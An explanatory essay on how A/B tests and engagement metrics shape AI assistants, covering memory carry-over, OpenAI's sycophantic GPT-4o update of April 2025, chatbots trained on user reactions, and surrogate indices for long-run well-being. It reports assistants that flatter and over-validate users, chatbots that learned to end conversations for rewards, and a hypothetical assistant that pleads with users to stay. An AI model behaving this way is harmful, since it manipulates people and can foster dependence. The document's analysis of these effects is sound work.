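An assistant's memory can carry one version's influence into conversations with another. If a flattering model has stored notes about a user's "brilliant" business plan, its replacement will read them. Models also tend to repeat what they did earlier in a conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same while varying the model's previous behaviour, and found more carry-over for flattery and refusals than for invented facts. During training, Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the model that scored replies, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns.

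Carry-over can make a new version behave too much like the old one. Suppose an old model is warm in 30% of its replies and a new one would be warm in 60%, but old chats and memories keep it at 45% in the first week. The test then compares models that differ by 15 percentage points instead of 30. Swapping the arms halfway through would make the problem worse, because each group would still have its chats and memories from the first half. Companies can avoid the problem by testing on new users, though the results may not apply to existing ones.

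Companies can also randomise memory. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, a second group's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third group's received a summary of an intake questionnaire. A company that randomised both the model version and access to memory could test whether memory strengthens the effect of a flattering version.

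People with several accounts also make the arms look more alike than they should. With an even split, half of all people who have a work account and a personal account will get a different version on each, so both versions affect the same person's loneliness. Rival assistants make total use hard to measure. A colder model may cut someone's daily use from 30 minutes to 20, which the company's logs would show as a drop of ten minutes. But if the person spends eight of those ten minutes with a competitor's assistant, their total use falls by only two.

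Short tests also over-represent heavy users. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users open it every day and the other 900 open it once a month. A one-day test reaches all 100 daily users but only about 30 of the others, so daily users make up 77% of the sample. In a week-long test they make up 32%, still more than three times their true share. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that this bias can make test results differ from what happens after launch, and proposes a correction based on re-sampling.

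Heavy users can strongly affect an average even when the sample is representative. If 1% of users talk to an assistant for five hours a day and everyone else for ten minutes, that 1% accounts for almost a quarter of all minutes. Analysts often cap extreme values to reduce noise, but in a study of dependence the people above the cap may be the ones who matter most, so it is better to report their results separately as well.

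### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed an A/B test. OpenAI says it tries many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with newer data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement).

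The new model did well on automated tests with fixed prompts, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and their usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates and that a version called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

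The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI described the concerns more mildly, saying that some testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive reactions of users in the test than to these doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

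No public account suggests that the randomisation failed. The test could estimate HH's effect on ratings, preferences and return visits during the days it ran. It did not measure sycophancy, dependence or users' well-being, so testing more users would have made the favourable results more precise without revealing the harm. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

Even a test that measured sycophancy perfectly would have shown only whether HH was more sycophantic than GG, the late-March version to which OpenAI returned users. It would not have shown whether GG was acceptable, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also among the updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic.

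OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy on live traffic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users, based on a random sample of replies. This is evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show whether users were better off.

### Selecting versions that bring people back

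A company that repeatedly tests new versions and keeps whichever one brings the most people back is in effect training its model to increase return visits, even if no engineer sets that goal. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A company spokesperson told them that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people may also return because a model flatters them or leaves a conversation unfinished, and a company can't tell these reasons apart from the return rate alone.

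This pressure is weak and has probably played only a small part in shaping assistants so far. A decision to launch or reject one update provides at most one bit of information, whereas ordinary training uses scores for a huge number of replies. But the effect can add up over repeated tests. Suppose a company tests five candidates in each round, and return visits and flattery have a correlation of 0.3 across candidates. On average, the candidate with the most return visits is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for return visits, and therefore about 0.35 above it for flattery (0.3 × 1.16). If each round starts from the last winner and the candidates keep varying as much as before, ten rounds add about 3.5 standard deviations of flattery. The real increase would be smaller, because test results are noisy and companies also reject candidates for other reasons.

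Training directly on users' reactions has a much larger effect. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a model to predict whether a reply would keep the user chatting. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score, so Chai was selecting for longer chats at every message instead of at every launch. In A/B tests, average conversations became up to 70% longer. The company screened models in tests of about twelve hours, then followed the most promising ones for 30 days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

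Training chatbots to earn hearts from users can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three chatbots for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Greater weight made the chatbots more cheerful, and hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at a weight of 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3.

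The chatbots also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Training on whether people keep chatting, as Chai did, would discourage this.

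Meta chose heart reactions partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and the live test measured hearts rather than return visits. The test showed that training on reactions can change both an assistant's behaviour and users' reactions, but not whether anyone used the chatbot more or felt better.

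A/B tests can also reveal that training has gone too far, as long as the damage affects something they measure. When Nie and colleagues trained the twelfth version of Meta's characters, their scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. But in the live test, people who used the product used it 2.9% less on average. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

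### Adding well-being to a test

A company can measure well-being by surveying random samples of users from each arm. *Position* (2026) proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. To preserve the benefits of randomisation, the company should draw the samples when it assigns users to arms and contact everyone sampled after the same interval. Email is preferable to a pop-up in the app, which would miss people who had stopped using it.

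Sampling replies instead of users would also distort the results. Chai asks for a rating on 5% of its chatbots' replies, according to Irvine and colleagues. That is a reasonable way to judge replies, but an average of the ratings mostly reflects heavy users. Someone who receives 200 replies a week gets about ten rating requests, while someone who receives 20 gets about one.

The sample required is modest for a large company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations, the company would need about 6,300 completed surveys per arm, which means inviting about 21,000 people per arm if 30% respond.

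A bigger problem, described earlier, is that the version may change who responds, but researchers can calculate how far this could distort the result. Suppose a company invites 5,000 users from each arm. With a neutral model, 1,500 respond and 20% of them are lonely. With a warm model, 1,800 respond and 22% are lonely. Warmth seems to raise loneliness by two percentage points, but 300 of the warm arm's respondents may have answered only because they liked the model. The table shows what happens if we remove those 300 people, assuming that warmth never makes anyone less willing to respond.

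| Who the 300 extra respondents are | Lonely among the other 1,500 in the warm arm | Effect compared with the neutral arm |
|---|---|---|
| All lonely | 96 (6.4%) | −13.6 points |
| None lonely | 396 (26.4%) | +6.4 points |

The effect on people who would respond whichever arm they were assigned to could therefore be anywhere from a large benefit to a moderate harm. A gap of six percentage points in response rates is enough to make the survey almost uninformative. The company can pay people to respond, and it can also try much harder to reach a random sample of those who didn't. Equal response rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since different kinds of people may have responded in each arm.

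For rare crises, labelled conversations are a more useful measure than average well-being. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, that is 70 people in each arm. If a new version raised the number to 84, the test would probably miss the increase, because the difference of 14 is barely larger than its standard error of about 12. A reliable test would need roughly 600,000 users per arm, which is feasible for ChatGPT but for few other products.

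### Random reminders to take a break

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in average outcome between the groups as the company assigned them, including people who never used what they were offered. Suppose a company offers a "friendly" personality setting to a random half of its users, and a quarter of that half turn it on. If average loneliness is 0.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the other half, the intention-to-treat effect is −0.1. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole difference comes from the quarter who accepted, and the average effect on them is −0.1 ÷ 0.25 = −0.4.

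A company can't easily assign how much people use an assistant, but researchers can still study the effects of use with an *encouragement design*. Everyone has the same product, and a random half receives a nudge to use it more or less. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long sessions. A company could show such reminders to a random half of users to learn whether shorter sessions make people less lonely.

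Let Z be 1 for people who get reminders and 0 for everyone else, D be 1 for people who keep their sessions under an hour, and Y be loneliness. The effect of shorter sessions on people who shorten them because of the reminder is

effect on compliers = {E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]} ÷ {E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]}

Suppose reminders raise the share of people with short sessions from 40% to 50% and lower average loneliness from 4.00 to 3.95. The estimated effect of short sessions on loneliness is −0.05 ÷ 0.10 = −0.5 points.

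Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* explains why the division works. *Always-takers* keep their sessions short with or without a reminder, *never-takers* carry on either way, *compliers* stop only if reminded, and *defiers* stop only if not reminded. The method assumes that there are no defiers, although a user who resents being told to stop might become one. It also assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only by shortening sessions. Under these assumptions, reminders don't change the average loneliness of always-takers or never-takers, so the whole difference comes from compliers, who make up 10% of users.

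The assumption that a reminder works only through session length, known as the *exclusion restriction*, is doubtful here. A reminder may prompt someone to phone a friend while they keep chatting, or make them ashamed of how long they have been talking to a machine. Suppose the reminder lowers everyone's loneliness by 0.03 points by making them think about their friends. Only 0.02 of the 0.05-point difference then comes from shorter sessions, and the true effect on compliers is −0.2, not the estimated −0.5. Dividing by 0.10 makes the error in the estimate ten times the reminder's direct effect.

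If a reminder directly affects well-being, the resulting error in the estimated effect of use is larger when the reminder barely reduces use. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports a legal complaint's account of an experiment in which time-limit prompts cut teenagers' average TikTok use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The tool's default prompt was set at 60 minutes a day, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). If a similar prompt for an assistant directly lowered loneliness by just 0.01 points, dividing by the 1.5-minute reduction would give a false benefit of 0.4 points for each hour of reduced use. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. A more forceful prompt might reduce use more, but Spotify notes that an intrusive prompt is also more likely to affect the outcome directly.

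A company that only wants to know whether to send reminders can use the intention-to-treat effect, which includes everything the reminders do and doesn't require the exclusion restriction. The effect on compliers measures the effect of use itself, but only for people who stop when reminded. People who find it hard to control their use are more likely to be never-takers, so even a perfect encouragement study may reveal little about how cutting down would affect the most dependent users.

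## When short-run and long-run effects differ

A company that tests a friendlier model for a week can be wrong about the following year in two ways. The model's effect on return visits may shrink, grow or reverse, or return visits may stay high all year while users become lonelier. A longer test would reveal a change in return visits, but the company would also have to measure loneliness to detect an increase in it.

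The *short-run effect* is the effect during an ordinary test of days or weeks. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines the long-run effect as the impact once a product has fully launched and users have changed their behaviour in response. Public evidence on how the two compare comes mostly from social media, search and streaming.

### How often effects reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the other way round. They also suspected that such reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting to read about.

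The best data on how well short-run results predict long-run ones come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms. Conclusions based on the first 14 days agreed with conclusions based on 63 days about 95% of the time. Relying on the 14-day data would never have led Netflix to launch a version whose 63-day result was clearly negative.

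This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, and always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The 14-day data picked out only 65% of the versions that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. The 63-day result was also an average over all 63 days, including the first 14, so a version that raised the measure by 1 point a day for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2 points a day for the next seven weeks would still have a positive average, of about 0.07.

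In several long tests, the later results differed from the early ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) includes the Facebook quality test and the YouTube test, and Sigerson and colleagues list both alongside the others.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
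| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and was higher by three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| Bing showed deliberately worse search results | Sessions per user rose for three days | Sessions per user fell |
| Pinterest added badges to draw people back | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

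Pinterest's effect shrank but did not reverse. The other four changes altered the quality or relevance of what people saw. The workshop participants considered reversals more likely with changes of that kind, with pricing, and with games that push players hard to spend money.

A worse product can look better at first. In a Bing experiment reported by Song, Shi and Fu (2013) in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Microsoft gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, inferior ranking algorithm for 47 days. On the first day, these users made over 2% more distinct queries per session than the control group, because they had to rephrase their searches to find what they wanted. They also came to have fewer sessions, but this drop took almost two weeks to become statistically clear. An assistant that misunderstands people could produce the same pattern,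 since they would have to send more messages to get a useful answer.

Nobody can reliably say how common reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence is scarce and that long tests are not representative. Companies tend to reserve them for the most important changes. Teams usually stop an ordinary test early if the effect is very large, and are especially quick to stop one that is going badly, so they never learn how the effect would have developed. In many long tests, the company also keeps changing the version it is testing, so the result reflects the whole series of changes rather than the original one.

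### Why effects change

*Novelty* is the simplest reason for an effect to fade. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a study of tests at Microsoft, describes it as a desire to use new technology that tends to diminish over time. People may talk to an assistant more in the week it gets a new voice, to hear what it sounds like. *Primacy* works in the opposite direction, because people are used to the old version and a good change can look poor until they adapt. The workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they alter a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

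*Habituation* is a weakening response to something repeated many times. For example, the tenth compliment from an assistant may please someone less than the first. The extra appeal of warm models faded in this way during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Users also learn from experience and change what they do. People who keep seeing poor adverts on Google, for instance, become less likely to click on any advert. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolates this learning. During a test, the difference in clicks between the two groups combines the immediate effect of showing more adverts with the effect of what people have learned from them. After about three months, Google therefore gives both groups the same version, and any difference that remains must come from their earlier experience. The learned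 effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about half over two years.

A company could use the same design to find out whether a flattering assistant creates lasting habits. It would give one group a flattering model and another a neutral one for three months, then give everyone the neutral model. If the first group still came back more often or asked for more reassurance, the flattery would have changed their habits. The company would have to clear both groups' chat histories and the assistant's saved memories before the switch, so that earlier chats didn't influence the neutral model's replies.

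A small increase in the share of users who leave each month adds up over time and can outweigh an early gain in use. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users leave each month, and a new version raises this to 6% but makes the people who stay use it 3% more. Total use is about 2% higher with the new version after one month, but it is lower from the third month on, long after most tests would have ended. After a year, 48% of the original users remain with the new version, compared with 54% with the old one, and total use is about 9% lower.

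### How much a short test can miss

According to the workshop participants, a change in how a social media platform ranks content can affect the number of daily users with a *half-life* of around one month. This means that the effect takes about a month to reach half of its long-run size. If it approaches that size smoothly, then

effect(t) = long-run effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where t is the number of days since the change and h is the half-life. Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves, the same general shape, described learning about Google's adverts reasonably well. The table shows the share of the long-run effect that has appeared by the end of a test when h is 30 days. The last column gives the average over the whole test.

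| Length of test | Share on the last day | Average share over the test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 28% |
| 90 days | 88% | 58% |

A small effect is also harder to detect. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so an effect 15% as large takes about 45 times as many users to detect. A week-long test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a change won't affect return visits over a year.

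Dividing the day-7 result by 0.15 gives the long-run effect only if the half-life is 30 days. If return visits are 0.3 percentage points higher on day 7, the long-run effect would be 2.0 points with a half-life of 30 days, 1.1 points with 15 days and 3.9 points with 60 days. One week of noisy data isn't enough to tell which half-life is right.

Half-lives seem to vary. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test of advert volume at the music service Pandora, in which effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. With a half-life of 30 days, an effect would grow by only a third after the second month. The formula also applies only to effects that keep growing in the same direction, so it cannot describe novelty that wears off or any of the reversals. Researchers have more flexible ways to predict long-run effects from short-run measures, but these require other assumptions.

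### Lasting engagement is not evidence of well-being

Suppose one change to an assistant makes its answers more accurate, and another makes it plead with people to stay whenever they say goodbye. Each raises return visits by 2%, both after two weeks and after two years, so the short test correctly predicts the long-run effect on return visits. But the first change may have made people's lives easier while the second made some of them dependent, and return visits wouldn't show the difference even after two years.

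Netflix's 95% agreement therefore provides no evidence about well-being, because it compares one measure with a later version of itself. The agreement could have been just as high even if every successful change had made viewers unhappier. For the same reason, OpenAI could have tested the flattering GPT-4o update for a year with the same measures and still missed harm to users.

A reasonable objection is that people tend to leave products that make them miserable, so engagement over several years might be a rough guide to well-being even if engagement over a week is not. The Facebook and YouTube tests give this some support, since low-quality content raised engagement at first but lowered it later.

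But the objection holds only if people notice the harm, blame the product and are able to leave. That is plausible for clickbait, which disappoints readers within seconds, but much less so for dependence, which by definition can include difficulty cutting down. If an assistant makes people dependent, the users it harms may be the ones who keep returning, and a longer test of engagement would make the assistant look better.

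Few long experiments have measured both use and well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. People were randomly assigned to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce political hostility. Across the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People given the alternatives reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

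People spent less time on Facebook and more on X, with no detectable change in how they felt. Time on either platform could still be harmful, because the extension changed all three feeds at once and a benefit from less Facebook could have cancelled out a harm from more X. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones.

Other platform tests suggest that average well-being is hard to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to content ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who got a ranking system meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" with a six-month *holdout*, a random group that did not get it. It found no difference in general well-being. But a small average effect can hide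 serious harm to a few people, so a company would also need to measure effects separately for groups it had reason to worry about, such as people who were already lonely.

### From feeds to assistants

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that companies may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's model or system prompt, but the long tests they describe come from services such as feeds, search, advertising and travel booking. The same reasons for change should still apply to assistants, because users of any product get used to it, learn about it or leave. The effect of flattery could plausibly reverse too. Like clickbait, flattery can get a good reaction at first but reduce trust once people realise that the praise means little. This is only an analogy, though, and some users may never tire of flattery.

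The platforms' experience that reversals are rare is a much weaker guide. A change to a ranking algorithm affects which posts people see, whereas making an assistant warmer can change the tone of everything it writes to them. An assistant with memory may also behave differently after six months because it has stored more information about the user, so the behaviour being tested can grow stronger over time. The one-month half-life comes from the number of people who open a social media app each day, and there's no reason to expect friendships, loneliness or dependence to change at the same speed.

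Long tests may also be harder to run on assistants. Facebook could keep a group on a feed with fewer quality signals for two years, but few people would accept a two-year-old model while everyone else got better ones. A company could instead withhold only the behaviour it wants to test. For example, it could give a random group every new model with instructions to be less warm, and compare that group with other users for as long as the instructions stayed in place.

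## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measures

A company that updates its assistant every few weeks can't wait a year to learn how each update affects people's well-being. It can measure things that change during a test, such as hours of use or how much people feel the assistant helped them, and use them to predict well-being a year later. A short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome is called a *surrogate*. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

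### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the new experiment, where researchers know which version each user got but not how users will be doing in a year. The second is a set of older records that include both people's surrogates and their long-run outcomes. These records don't have to come from an experiment.

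The first step is to use the older records to estimate

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is well-being after a year, S stands for the surrogates, and X stands for facts about users from before the test, such as their age. The function h, called the *surrogate index*, gives the average later well-being of people with surrogates s and characteristics x. The second step is to calculate h for every user in the new experiment, and the third is to compare the arms:

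predicted long-run effect = average h with the new version − average h with the old version

If h is a weighted sum of the surrogates, this is the same as multiplying the new version's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adding the results.

The prediction equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. In the table, W is the version a user gets, P is the data set a person belongs to, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

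| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X | In the experiment, the version a user gets has nothing to do with how they would fare under either version |
| Surrogacy | Y ⊥ W given S and X | Among users with the same surrogates and characteristics, knowing the version would not improve a prediction of later well-being |
| Comparability | Y ⊥ P given S and X | The same surrogates and characteristics go with the same later well-being in the older records and in the experiment |

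A company can guarantee random assignment, but it can't test the other two assumptions with these data, because nobody in the experiment has a long-run outcome yet and the older records don't show who got which version.

Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. In records from informative adverts, many of the people who click go on to buy. A clickbait advert also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would wrongly predict more sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error.

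### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. In Riverside county, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The team set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of data. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received training there.

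| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the true effect. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last would have given a prediction of 11.7 points, almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded.

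The team had the full data, so it could also test the assumptions. With surrogates from only one quarter, employment was still 5.2 points higher among people in the programme than among people in the control group with the same surrogates, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, as employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same surrogates. This seems to have had little effect on the estimate, perhaps because a gap that is the same in both arms cancels out when researchers compare them.

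Job training was a fairly easy test, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and early employment is an obvious predictor of later employment. Even so, the estimate depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Athey and colleagues calculate that without it, the same six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

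### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a company has fitted this index for its assistant:

predicted well-being = 50 − 2 × daily hours of use + 6 × felt-helped score

Well-being is scored from 0 to 100, and the felt-helped score is the average answer, from 1 to 5, to a question about how much the assistant helps. In a two-week test, a warmer version adds 0.5 hours of use a day and 0.3 points to the felt-helped score. The predicted effect on well-being a year later is −2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = +0.8 points, so the company launches the warmer version.

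Now suppose the warmer version also leads people to neglect their friends, which lowers well-being by 1.5 points over the year but affects neither surrogate. The true effect is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the company has made its users worse off by relying on a test that predicted a benefit. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a surrogate points in the opposite direction to the long-run effect.

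Testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The index can also look misleadingly precise in a small test. Sigerson and colleagues note that its confidence intervals are often much narrower than those for the long-run outcome itself, particularly when the surrogates explain little of the variation in that outcome. If hours and felt-helped scores explain 10% of the variation in well-being, the standard error of the predicted effect is about a third (√0.1) of what it would be if the company measured well-being directly. The interval leaves out any part of well-being that the surrogates don't capture, including the lost friendships.

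Researchers can add a surrogate for the missing path, such as the time people spend with friends during the test. They can also calculate how strong a missing path would have to be to change the decision. Here, any unrecorded harm above 0.8 points would make the true effect negative. Athey and colleagues give a formula for this kind of calculation. If the company assumes that the new version changes well-being by at most 1.5 points through paths other than the surrogates, the true effect lies between about −0.7 and +2.3. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method for calculating the range of possible long-run effects when researchers don't know how closely the version and the outcome remain linked among people with the same surrogate values.

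### When the weights are wrong

The index can also fail because its weights come from older records in which hours of use were not randomly assigned. If lonely people use the assistant more, the weight on hours will partly reflect loneliness.

Suppose that time with the assistant has no effect on well-being at all. A fifth of users are lonely, and their well-being is 12 points lower than other people's. They average three hours a day with the assistant, compared with one hour for everyone else, and within each group daily hours have a variance of 1.28. If felt-helped scores are unrelated to both loneliness and hours, the regression gives

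weight on hours = −12 × (0.2 × 0.8 × 2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 2² + 1.28) = −3.84 ÷ 1.92 = −2

The company's index uses this weight, although the true weight is zero. It therefore subtracts a point from the warmer version's predicted effect because of half an hour of harmless use.

The error can also go the other way. In the survey of Character.AI users described earlier, people who used the service more intensively had higher well-being. An index fitted to such data could give hours of use a positive weight, so that any change that kept people chatting longer would raise their predicted well-being.

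Randomising the new experiment doesn't solve this problem, because the weights come from the older records. If those records include how lonely people were at the start, the company can add that to X, but unmeasured confounders remain.

### Tests at Netflix and Pandora

The Netflix comparison of 14-day and 63-day results, described earlier, tested a surrogate index. Zhang and colleagues used each day's value of the measure as a separate surrogate. They learned the weights either from data on the same users before the experiment or from a similar experiment, and both approaches worked about equally well.

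The index's *recall* was 65%, meaning that it picked out 65% of the clearly beneficial versions. Its *precision* was 79%, meaning that launching based on the index would have produced launches of which 79% were clearly beneficial at 63 days. The other 21% had no clear effect.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough to justify shorter tests. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many improvements with two-week tests as with two-month ones, but it could run up to four times as many in the same period. They assume that extra tests need few resources and that the benefits of separate changes add up. They also treat a missed improvement as the main consequence of an error, but for well-being, a missed harm may matter more.

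*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Pandora played different numbers of adverts to almost 35 million listeners for 21 months. More adverts reduced listening, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, at about three times the size a one-month test would have suggested.

The team then tried to recover the long-run effect without comparing the experiment's groups. They applied standard methods for non-experimental data to the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose exposure to adverts varied for ordinary reasons.

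| Method | Change in listening hours for one extra advert per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Same, adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

Each method overstated the effect on hours, and adjusting for more characteristics made the estimate worse. For the listeners in the last row, the experimental effect was −2.3%. Goli and colleagues suspect that the overstatement was partly due to a limit on how often a person could hear the same advert. People who listened for many hours used up the adverts available to them, so they heard fewer per hour. In the non-experimental data, more adverts also appeared to make people less likely to take out a paid subscription, but in the experiment each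 extra advert per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

Goli and colleagues didn't test a surrogate index, but the first step of the index relies on the same kind of data, and Pandora had far more of it than most researchers will ever have about loneliness. Sigerson and colleagues report that many experts at their workshop expected this sort of bias on their own platforms. But an index with the wrong weights can still usually lead to the right decision, and two companies said that results from a surrogate index were highly correlated with long-run results in their experiments.

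How long a test needs to run also depends on the outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Dependence and friendship could differ in the same way, so two weeks of data might predict one much better than the other.

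### Learning from past experiments

A company can avoid confounding in the weights by learning them from past experiments instead of individual users. Each experiment provides one data point, which pairs its effect on a short-run measure with its effect on the long-run outcome. If the changes that raised felt-helped scores most also raised well-being most a year later, the felt-helped score is a promising surrogate. Loneliness can't create this pattern by itself, because each effect comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

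Chance can create it, however. Suppose that, by luck, slightly more cheerful people end up in the new version's arm. They report feeling more helped, and a year later they also report higher well-being. The experiment then seems to have raised both, even if the two versions are identical. This problem is called *correlated measurement error*:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

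*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Netflix, shows that running more experiments doesn't remove the bias if each one is just as noisy. For example, suppose the true effects on felt-helped scores have a variance of 1 across experiments and are unrelated to the effects on well-being. Chance adds another 1 to the variance of the estimated effects on felt-helped scores, and the errors in the two estimates have a covariance of 0.5. Regressing the well-being estimates on the felt-helped estimates then gives a slope of (0 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.25, although the true slope is zero. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the slope falls to 0.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.045. With ten times as many experiments of the same size, it stays at 0.25.

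Splitting each experiment solves the problem without extra users. The company randomly divides the users in each experiment into halves A and B, and calculates every effect separately in each half. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the luck is different, so

slope = Cov(short-run effect in A, long-run effect in B) ÷ Cov(short-run effect in A, short-run effect in B)

In the example this gives 0 ÷ 1 = 0, apart from random variation. The denominator also uses two halves, because the ordinary variance of the short-run effects would include noise and make any real slope look too small. Bibaut and colleagues propose a related method that pairs each user's data with an estimate from everyone else in the same experiment.

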